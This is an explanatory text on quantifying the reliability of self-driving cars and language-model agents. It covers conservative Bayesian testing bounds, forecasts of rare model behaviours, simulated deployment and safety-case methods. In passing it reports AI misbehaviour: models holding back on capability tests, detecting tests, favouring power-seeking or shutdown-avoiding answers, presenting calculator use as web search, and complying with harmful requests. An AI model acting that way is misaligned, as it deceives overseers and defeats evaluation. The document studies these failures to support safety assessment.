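In Zhao and colleagues' example, $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ is one hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The method requires less driving than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles only if the assessor starts out at least about 50% sure.

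A longer test also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering target $\varepsilon$. The assessor has stated no belief about rates below $\varepsilon$, so the worst-case prior always allows the true rate to be exactly $\varepsilon$.

The assessor can rely on 69 million miles, rather than the larger number Kalra and Paddock calculated, only by justifying 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers before it has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still need to find out how to support beliefs strong enough for the levels of safety people want. The method's advantage is that it makes this belief explicit, so other people can challenge it.

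Deaths during the test greatly increase the mileage that the conservative method requires. Kalra and Paddock found that it would take about 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% below the human rate. Zhao and colleagues expect about 43 deaths over that distance. With 43 deaths and the same 90% initial belief, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles.

A prior is conservative only for a particular question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer the other gives results that are too optimistic.

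### Software that may have no faults

A simple program may have no faults, in which case its failure rate is exactly zero. The car's speed limiter is a good candidate, since engineers can prove that its few lines of code meet their specification. They may still doubt the specification, so they might be 70% sure that the limiter is fault-free.

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ in the conservative formula gives

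$$c = \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

With $\theta = 0.7$, about 21,000 clean tests give 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 under the basic bound. The benefit is larger for long-term predictions. Software that fails once in 10,000 tasks will almost certainly fail at some point in a million. But the limiter will never fail if it is fault-free, so its chance of getting through its whole working life is at least the chance that it is fault-free, however long that life is. Clean tests never lower that chance, so it is still at least 70% after 21,000 of them, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only about a 2% chance of surviving another million tasks.

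A single software failure removes this benefit, because it proves that the program has a fault. The argument also does not apply to the car's learned driving software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, write that nobody can expect such software to be fault-free, because its machine learning is imperfect and driving is complex. This is a good reason to put simple components between the learned software and the controls.

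### Tests that share a cause

All the calculations so far assume the trials are independent. Suppose the 30,000 test invoices come from 300 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The test then contains only 300 independent trials, one per layout. It supports the claim that the agent misreads fewer than 1 in 100 layouts, a hundred times weaker than the claim the owner thought it supported.

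Salako and Zhao studied what happens if an assessor merely suspects that failures come in clusters. Their model has an overall failure rate $x$ and a separate chance $\lambda$ that a task fails if the previous one failed. If $\lambda$ is greater than $x$, failures tend to cluster. In the extreme case, where $\lambda$ is 1, every task has the same result as the first. With an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000, such a system has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

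Suppose the assessor is 70% sure that the software has no faults but gives a probability $\phi$ to failures that cluster. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest justified confidence that the failure rate is below $b$ approaches

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + (1-b)\,\phi}.$$

If $\phi$ is 10%, this limit is 87.5%, and more testing can't raise it to 95%. The assessor would need $\phi$ to be below about 3.7% to reach 95%.

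If the assessor rules out fault-free software, a long enough run of tests without failures can lower confidence. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor is initially 75% sure that the software fails at most once in 100,000 tasks, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Confidence rises at first, then falls as the failure-free run gets longer. Software that fails once in 100,000 tasks would almost certainly have failed within a million, so a failure-free run of that length is strong evidence against it. The extreme clustered system would still have passed easily, so it becomes the more likely explanation. For example, the tests may have been easier than real tasks, or the program that scores them may have missed failures.

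An isolated failure can increase an assessor's confidence in the long run, because it shows that the system recovers and the scoring program works. Salako and Zhao found cases in which some failures left the assessor more confident than a record with no failures would have.

Few engineers would expect to meet a system with $\lambda = 1$, and the method includes it only because the assessor hasn't ruled it out. But a milder case is easy to imagine. If the motorway car copes badly with low winter sun and its makers test it only from April to September, it could finish the test without a failure whether they drive it one million kilometres or ten million.

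### Representative conditions, updates and missed failures

The test must also draw its cases from the mix the system will meet in use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Suppose that all 30,000 test invoices were domestic, but 2% of the invoices the agent handles in use are foreign. The clean record then puts no limit on the error rate for foreign invoices. If the agent gets all of them wrong, its overall error rate is at least 2%, or 200 times the bound that the test seemed to establish.

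The human benchmark has to match the conditions too. Motorways generally have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets, so comparing the motorway car with drivers on all roads would make it look safer than it is. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025), by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues at Waymo, therefore gives separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets in several US urban areas. Earlier benchmarks covered only surface streets.

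*Certified Control* (2021) says that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from the miles driven before it. Discarding all of that evidence seems excessive if the change is small, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an assessor can keep after a software update. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance required with the 90% initial belief. The new version needs no further driving if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million more if the assessor is 80% sure.

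The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met a very strict target, but is only 80% sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. An extremely long clean record for the old version can even increase the amount of driving required, because the better the old version appears to be, the more likely it is that the new one is worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

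The bound also depends on testers noticing failures. If they catch only half of the agent's errors, 30,000 apparently clean invoices support a bound of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Errors are easy to miss when the correct answer is unclear, for instance if a supplier never complains about an underpayment.

Car companies have often reported how frequently a human safety driver takes over, partly because takeovers are much more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues argue that the takeover rate is a poor measure of safety. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and some dangerous situations go unnoticed because no crash follows. As the car improves, its safety driver may also trust it more and pay less attention. The number of takeovers would then fall faster than the number of dangerous situations.

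### What the record leaves out

Even if testers notice every failure, their records may not show what kind each one was. Salako and Muhammad examined how much this matters in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026). They considered a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). In their example, an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor's total failure rate is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ per decision, and needs 95% confidence in a chosen bound.

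Until the monitor fails, the required number of failure-free decisions is the same whether or not the record distinguishes the two kinds of failure. But suppose that confidence in the monitor reaches 95% and the monitor then fails once. If the record doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, enough failure-free operation can restore the lost confidence. After a very long earlier record, this takes about 9 billion further decisions.

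If the record shows which kind of failure occurred, the assessor may never regain 95% confidence. The stated beliefs limit the total failure rate but not the rate of each kind, so a good monitor might sometimes miss dangers but never intervene needlessly. In the worst case, the assessor believed that every good monitor was like this. A single needless intervention then proves that the monitor isn't a good one, and no amount of failure-free operation afterwards can change that.

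Salako and Muhammad also tried adding the belief that each kind of failure has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$. This made recovery possible, but a monitor with about 900 billion failure-free decisions before the failure needed about 10 trillion more, about a thousand times as many as when the record did not specify the kind of failure.

So an assessor who uses the less detailed record can reach an overly optimistic conclusion, even with a method designed to be conservative. The method finds the worst prior for the data it is given, and those data lack the detail that would have lowered confidence in the monitor. For incomplete records, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that fits the record and using the lowest result.

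The size of the gap is less informative than its existence, because it depends on beliefs about probabilities as small as $10^{-15}$, which nobody can measure. Salako and Muhammad also describe their reliability targets as illustrative, and they assume that the assessor can correctly classify each decision as right or wrong. This is difficult when the monitor intervenes, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation. They should record the type of each failure from the start, because it may be impossible to recover later.

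### What a bound on the rate leaves open

Failure-free testing reduces epistemic uncertainty only about the rate of a defined kind of failure under stated conditions. Developers can use an upper bound on that rate to decide how quickly to release a system to more users. They can't tell from the bound which tasks will fail or how much damage the failures will do. For example, an agent that overpays one invoice in 20,000 by a euro has the same failure rate as an agent that empties the firm's account once in every 20,000 invoices.

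The calculation also depends on what the testers count as a failure. If they check only whether each payment is correct, the agent could agree to new payment terms in the firm's name a dozen times and still finish 30,000 invoices without a recorded failure. This is ontological uncertainty, which the bound doesn't reduce. Reading a few hundred of the agent's complete records, including the emails it sent, would be more likely to reveal the problem than scoring another 30,000 payments.

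The assessor must also base the probabilities that describe their doubts on something other than the length of the record. In the example with the 87.5% limit, the obstacle is the 10% chance that failures cluster. To reduce that chance, engineers need to look for shared causes of failure, for instance by checking which layouts the agent treats alike or by deliberately driving the car into low winter sun.

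## Forecasting rare and untested behaviour

Counting failures in a test doesn't show how close the system came to failing in the cases it got right. If the invoice agent correctly handles 1,000 emails about changed bank details, it may have had a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong on one of them and a one-in-ten chance on another. Researchers now measure these chances and use them to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They also try to forecast how often known faults will occur after a release, whether a model would repeat an answer, and what future models will be able to do.

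### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model can give different answers to the same query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A single good answer is weak evidence about this probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model complied with 1.6% of them when asked once, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

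Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment from a small test:

1. They draw a sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of queries above it on the other.
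4. They extend the line to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follow one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ satisfies $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$ when $\psi$ is large, where $a$ is negative. If one query in $n$ scores above $Q(n)$, that share is $1/n$, so

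$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The tail score therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ divides $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one email in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of making the invoice agent change a supplier's bank details without checking, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. Then $-\log_{10} p$ falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If this pattern continues, it falls to about 2.7 for one email in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000, which gives chances of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The owner would almost certainly have seen no failure in the 1,000 test emails.

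### How accurate the extrapolation is

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had another model write requests for hazardous information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

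The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer can't tell beforehand which of these groups its forecast will fall into.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller test on complete answers, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest chance would exceed one half. They also forecast how 100,000 standing instructions would affect a model's multiple-choice answers about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On individual questions, the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But when no instruction in the test had made the model prefer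 the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

Even if every query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer, the combined risk over many queries can be high. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts of the combined risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

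Measuring such small chances requires sampling many answers to each query. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 by using a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If that version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, the answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their method requires access to the model's internals, which the invoice agent's owner probably doesn't have.

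### One distribution, and enough of it

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use a more capable model in new ways.

A test may miss rare dangerous prompts even when its queries come from the right distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the test results would then describe only the ordinary prompts.

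They tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast about 60 times too low.

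This looks worse than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported, and the prompts may explain why. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for each hazardous substance from a single instruction to one model, so the queries were probably much more alike than real users' messages. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that fitting a line to the top ten scores in the usual way produces forecasts that are slightly too high on average, even if the tail is perfectly straight. That bias can hide some underestimates, but it isn't a reliable safety margin.

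Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. However, without a safeguard against raising the risk, fine-tuning can make a model easier to forecast by making it more dangerous. When they left the safeguard out, the error still fell, from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

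Another approach is to search for severe behaviour while keeping track of how rare it is. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a one-in-1,000 event, they might find the worst tenth of the prompts, generate more prompts in that region, and repeat this twice, since $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the probability of extremely long answers. But their prompts are strings of word fragments generated from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when they switched to a different vocabulary. They therefore warn against treating the results as rates in actual use. Angell and colleagues similarly found that innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude.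 The probability that the invoice agent falls for a fraud therefore has no definite value until someone specifies who writes the emails and how.

### Forecasting the rate of known faults

For more common behaviour, developers can replay real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. The forecast for a given fault is the share of new replies that show it. This share can serve as an estimated rate because OpenAI samples the conversations uniformly, whereas Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 attack started from a run that had already gone wrong.

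OpenAI checked forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour after release and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares simulated deployment with the company's older tests on difficult prompts. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while the older tests did so in 7.

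The simulation had more difficulty beating the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate did in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. According to Williams and colleagues, the team fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, but they include a change to the method made after the model's release.

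The largest error was in forecasting how often the system would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real computing environments, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had matched the real one. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

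Another advantage of the method is that GPT-5.2 classed simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Testing an agent also requires simulating the mailboxes, files and websites it uses, because letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm being forecast.

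### Learning to forecast a single answer

The owner of the invoice agent may care more about its next payment than about rates. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A forecaster sees the prompt, working and answer from one run. In one task, it predicts the chance that another run would give the same answer. In the other, it predicts how much less likely that answer would be without a particular part of the prompt.

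The researchers produced the training data by running the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each altered version. Each forecaster started as a copy of the model it would predict. The researchers compared the forecasters with two much larger models, which read the same runs and estimated the same quantities, and with simple measurements inside the target model. The table shows rank correlations for Qwen3.5-2B, where 1 means that the forecasts put all the cases in the right order and 0 means that their order is unrelated to the right one.

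| Forecast by | Effect of removing part of the prompt | Chance of the same answer on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Simple internal measurement | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The trained forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computation. It had the advantage of training on thousands of the same model's runs, which the larger models had not seen.

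Levy and colleagues conclude that the working contains information about future behaviour that a reader would miss. Their results support this better for reruns than for altered prompts. With another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, removing the working from the forecaster's input lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32 for reruns, but only from 0.72 to 0.71 for altered prompts.

Distribution shift can also make a learned forecaster less accurate. The researchers trained forecasters on two of three problem sets (mathematics, factual claims and logic) and tested them on the third. For reruns, the correlations were between 0.005 and 0.24, and further training on the new problems raised them to between 0.19 and 0.54. For altered prompts, the extra training raised them from between 0.37 and 0.65 to between 0.64 and 0.85.

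The owner could use such a forecaster to send the least repeatable payments to a clerk, but this would not catch consistent errors. An agent that misreads the apostrophes on Swiss invoices the same way every time would get a high repeatability score, even from a perfect forecaster.

### Abilities of models that nobody has trained yet

Developers commit money to a large model before they can test it, so they extrapolate from smaller ones. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, and researchers have fitted curves to this trend since at least 2020. But a firm that buys an agent to read invoices needs to know whether it will read them correctly, and that doesn't follow directly from the loss.

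In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. On some tasks, models scored near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose successively larger models copy 50%, 70%, 90% and 97% of the digits in a ten-digit account number correctly. If the errors are independent, they get the whole number right about 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 74% of the time.

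Schaeffer's argument gives forecasters a good reason to measure partial success. The jump still matters, because a payment to an account number with one wrong digit fails. Changing the metric also doesn't always remove the jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities still appeared abruptly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such abilities are harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

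Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to pretraining loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend. Small experimental choices also affected the results. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could reverse which training data seemed better, and scores on one set of common-sense questions followed an erratic trend in one study and a clean one in another.

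Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute, and fits a simple law to it without using loss as an intermediate step. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) had identified the inconsistent relation between loss and task scores as a basic weakness of loss-based forecasts.

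The disagreement is partly about conditions. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled settings, but in realistic settings these laws frequently fail because of noisy metrics and differences in training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. A developer that changes only the scale of its own training therefore has much better grounds for a forecast than a customer trying to predict the behaviour of a rival company's next model.

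Forecasts of a model's abilities also leave open how it will use them, as AISI found with Mythos 5.

### Which details are predictable

Forecasts are most accurate for averages over many similar cases, such as the loss on a large body of text or the rate of a common fault, because differences between individual cases largely cancel out. Ranking individual cases by risk also works fairly well if they resemble the cases the forecaster learned from. The worst case among millions may depend on a single unusual input, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain. The size at which a model will acquire an ability is also hard to predict, unless that ability has already improved steadily in smaller models trained the same way.

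None of these methods predicts exactly what a system will do with an email that nobody has written yet, and nearly all of them require someone to name the behaviour first. OpenAI's replays are a partial exception, because reviewers can search the new replies for unfamiliar faults. Williams and colleagues found that such a search would have revealed the calculator habit before the release of the first model that had it, but they checked in hindsight and the fault was fairly common.

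The invoice agent's owner could reasonably use a forecast error rate to decide how many clerk hours to pay for. A forecast of the worst email is too uncertain a basis for deciding how much money the agent may send without approval, so that limit should depend on how much the firm can afford to lose.

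## Safety cases that state their own doubts

Tests, forecasts and proofs all depend on assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether the combined evidence justifies releasing a system. Engineers set out the grounds for that judgement in a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that such cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power and could also help to govern the most capable AI models. If the engineers also record their reasons for doubting the case, whoever approves the system can see which risks they are accepting.

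### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each rests on evidence, such as a test result or a proof. Engineers often draw it as a tree that also shows the assumptions and the reasoning behind each division.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, use the example of a motorway driving system that must notice roadworks signs so that it can return control to the driver. They assume that the camera works properly and that the weather is within the specified limits. The argument then has two branches. One claims that the system recognises the signs if the assumptions hold, and the other that it notices when they don't hold and switches itself off. If $A$ means that the assumptions hold and $G$ that the system behaves safely, then

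$$P(G) = P(A)\,P(G \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(G \mid \text{not } A).$$

Suppose the assumptions hold 95% of the time, and the system behaves safely 99% of the time when they do. If it behaves safely in only 20% of the remaining cases, it behaves safely about 95.1% of the time overall. A fallback that raises the 20% to 90% brings the overall figure to about 98.6%, even though the engineers have learned nothing more about the weather the car will meet.

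### Where ignorance enters

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) defines assurance uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. This includes doubt about whether the top-level claim is the right one and whether the argument will remain valid over time. An assurance deficit is a particular gap in that knowledge. *Managing assurance deficits*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, describes these deficits as gaps in information about the system and its behaviour, and says there will always be some.

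Burton and Herd express the basic problem as an approximation between two quantities. In simplified form,

$$\frac{\text{test cases with property } P}{\text{all test cases}} \approx \Pr(G \text{ holds in use}).$$

Engineers can measure the left side, but it may differ from the right side, which is what matters to the car's passengers. The two sides can differ because the test cases don't match the mix of cases in use, or because $P$ (say, correctly labelling a picture) isn't the same as $G$ (say, avoiding a collision). Assurance uncertainty is ignorance of how much they differ.

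Some of that ignorance comes from the specification. To test whether a car detects pedestrians, engineers have to define a pedestrian, and their definition may leave out a person lying in the road or carrying a large mirror. More tests against the same definition won't reveal the omission. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that a complete definition of a pedestrian matters less.

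The evidence may also be weak. People may have labelled some test pictures wrongly, or collected them in a different country from the one where the car will drive. A large dataset with these faults can give a very precise but misleading measurement.

Even sound evidence may not support the conclusion. Suppose engineers add a detector to a car that flags inputs unlike the training data, and the detector performs well in tests. To conclude that it makes the car much safer, they must also show that unfamiliar inputs cause a substantial share of the car's failures. Burton and Herd think this is hard to show, because such inputs are rare, engineers struggle to define them precisely, and it is often unclear why a network made a particular error.

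### Established principles and learned software

In 2013, Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York summarised accepted practice for safety-critical software in four principles, plus one about confidence. Burton and Herd's analysis helps explain why learned software has trouble meeting these principles.

| Principle | Difficulty with learned software |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements cover the software's contribution to hazards | Nobody can list every situation or define every concept the software must handle |
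| Detailed requirements preserve the original intent | Engineers have to replace "avoid collisions" with measurable properties that may not be sufficient, and the training data add requirements that nobody wrote down |
| The software meets its requirements | Tests cover a sample of inputs, and proofs cover small regions or simplified models |
| Engineers identify and control hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces | Dangerous behaviour can occur without a programming error, under conditions that nobody has thought to test |
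| Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | Some of the largest doubts have no agreed measure |

The second principle shows the difference most clearly. For conventional software, an engineer can trace a line of code back to the requirement it implements. The motorway car's speed limiter, for example, implements a written limit of 110 km/h, and anybody can check that the code contains that number. But no weight in the car's vision network corresponds to "brake for a stationary lorry", so the engineers can only infer from examples that training has produced something close to that rule.

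A safety case for learned software is still possible despite these difficulties. Burton and Herd note that an earlier study produced a convincing case for a simple learned function, because its engineers could establish the relevant properties of the model and its surroundings with high certainty. For more complex functions, they recommend limiting the conditions of use to offset the remaining uncertainty.

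### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic is a method for calculating with incomplete evidence. An opinion about a claim consists of three masses that add up to 1: the belief $b$ that supports it, the disbelief $d$ that counts against it, and the uncertainty $u$ that the available evidence doesn't assign to either side. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the usual formulas are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

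With no tests, belief and disbelief are both 0 and uncertainty is 1. After one success and one failure, belief and disbelief are each 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.5. After 1,000 of each, belief and disbelief are both almost 0.5 and uncertainty is about 0.001. The estimated success rate is 50% in all three cases, but the amount of evidence behind it is very different.

Assessors convert an opinion into an estimated rate by adding a fraction $a$ of the uncertainty $u$ to the belief $b$, which gives $b + au$. The fraction $a$ is called the base rate and is usually 0.5 for a claim with two possible answers.

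Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to judge measurements against safety requirements. In an example based on theirs, a network has to recognise at least 98% of roadworks signs. It recognises 39,800 of 40,000 in a test, so its recall, the share of real signs that it finds, is 99.5%. The masses for belief, disbelief and uncertainty are roughly 0.995, 0.005 and 0.00005. The engineers use the lower end of the 95% interval, about 99.4%, as a cautious estimate, so the network seems to meet the target comfortably.

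The engineers then consider how far they trust the test. They give a belief of 0.995 to the claim that the labels are correct. For the claim that the pictures are representative of those in use, they choose masses of 0.99, 0 and 0.01, which correspond to an estimate of 99.5%. Subjective logic combines the opinions by "trust discounting", which multiplies the belief and disbelief from the test by the belief in each supporting claim and moves the rest into uncertainty:

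$$b = 0.995 \times 0.99 \times 0.995 \approx 0.980,$$
$$d = 0.995 \times 0.99 \times 0.005 \approx 0.005,$$
$$u = 1 - b - d \approx 0.015.$$

The estimated recall is now $0.980 + 0.5 \times 0.015$, or 98.76% when calculated from the unrounded masses. This is still above the target, but the lower confidence bound falls to about 96%, so the engineers can no longer claim with the required confidence that the network meets the target.

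The bound falls so far because an uncertainty of 0.015 is equivalent to having run only about 131 tests instead of 40,000. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from doubts about the labels and the pictures, so a million more pictures from the same source would hardly change the result. To bring the lower bound back above 98%, the engineers would have to reduce the total uncertainty to about 0.006, for example by checking the labels again and collecting pictures from other roads.

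Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied the same approach to a network that recognised 470 of 480 roadworks signs. Its measured recall was 98%, but the lower bound was 95.6% because the sample was small. The lower bound fell to 94% when they allowed for doubt about the network's calibration, meaning how well the probabilities it gives match its accuracy. They then assumed that the pictures covered only some of the specified combinations of conditions, such as wet roads at night. The lower bound was about 91% if the pictures covered 99% of the combinations, and about 70% if they covered 90%.

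These figures are easier to interpret as warnings than as measurements. In the first example, the estimate could be anywhere from 98.0% to 99.5% depending on the base rate, and 98.76% comes from the convention of splitting the uncertainty equally. The calculation also treats having unrepresentative pictures as if it were the same as having too few. If the test omitted night driving and the network recognises no signs at night, its recall could be far below 96%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further experiments are needed to test how well their distributions reflect the actual statistical uncertainty.

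Subjective logic still improves on the 99.5% figure alone because, like conservative Bayesian inference, it requires the engineers to state their beliefs, in this case about their labels and pictures.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, organises a safety case around defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. "All the test emails were in English, but a third of the firm's suppliers write in German" is a useful defeater because the firm can find out whether it matters, whereas "The tests may have been inadequate" is too vague to investigate.

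Engineers using this method write each step so that the claim follows logically from the statements below it. If they believe those statements and still doubt the claim, the argument must be missing a premise. Suppose the firm claims that its invoice agent will never pay into a changed bank account without confirmation, and its evidence is that the agent passed 1,000 tests. The claim follows only with further premises, such as that the tests resembled real frauds and that the agent can't tell when it is being tested. A reviewer can then challenge each premise individually.

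Engineers then investigate the defeaters. If the agent handles German emails as well as English ones, they can reject the first defeater and record why. If it doesn't, they have to change the system or weaken the claim, perhaps by sending German emails to a clerk. Some doubts would cost too much to resolve, and the safety case should explain why the risk they leave is acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish evidence that supports a claim from evidence that is only consistent with it. Suppose a model that can't carry out a certain cyberattack would fail a test of it 99% of the time, while one that can would fail 60% of the time, because the testers gave it poor tools or it held back. A failure is then 1.65 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. Someone who was 80% sure that the model lacked the ability should become only about 87% sure after seeing it fail.

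### Confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an "inability" argument, meaning an argument that a model is safe because it can't cause a certain kind of harm. The top-level claim was that deploying the model would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rested on two narrower ones, that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

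Barrett and colleagues distinguish confidence in a claim from any probability within the claim. They illustrate confidence with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. A developer can make a strong claim, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", and have little confidence in it, or make a weaker one, such as "there is at most a 1% chance of damage above a stated amount", and have more confidence in it. Readers therefore can't interpret a high confidence figure without knowing the exact claim.

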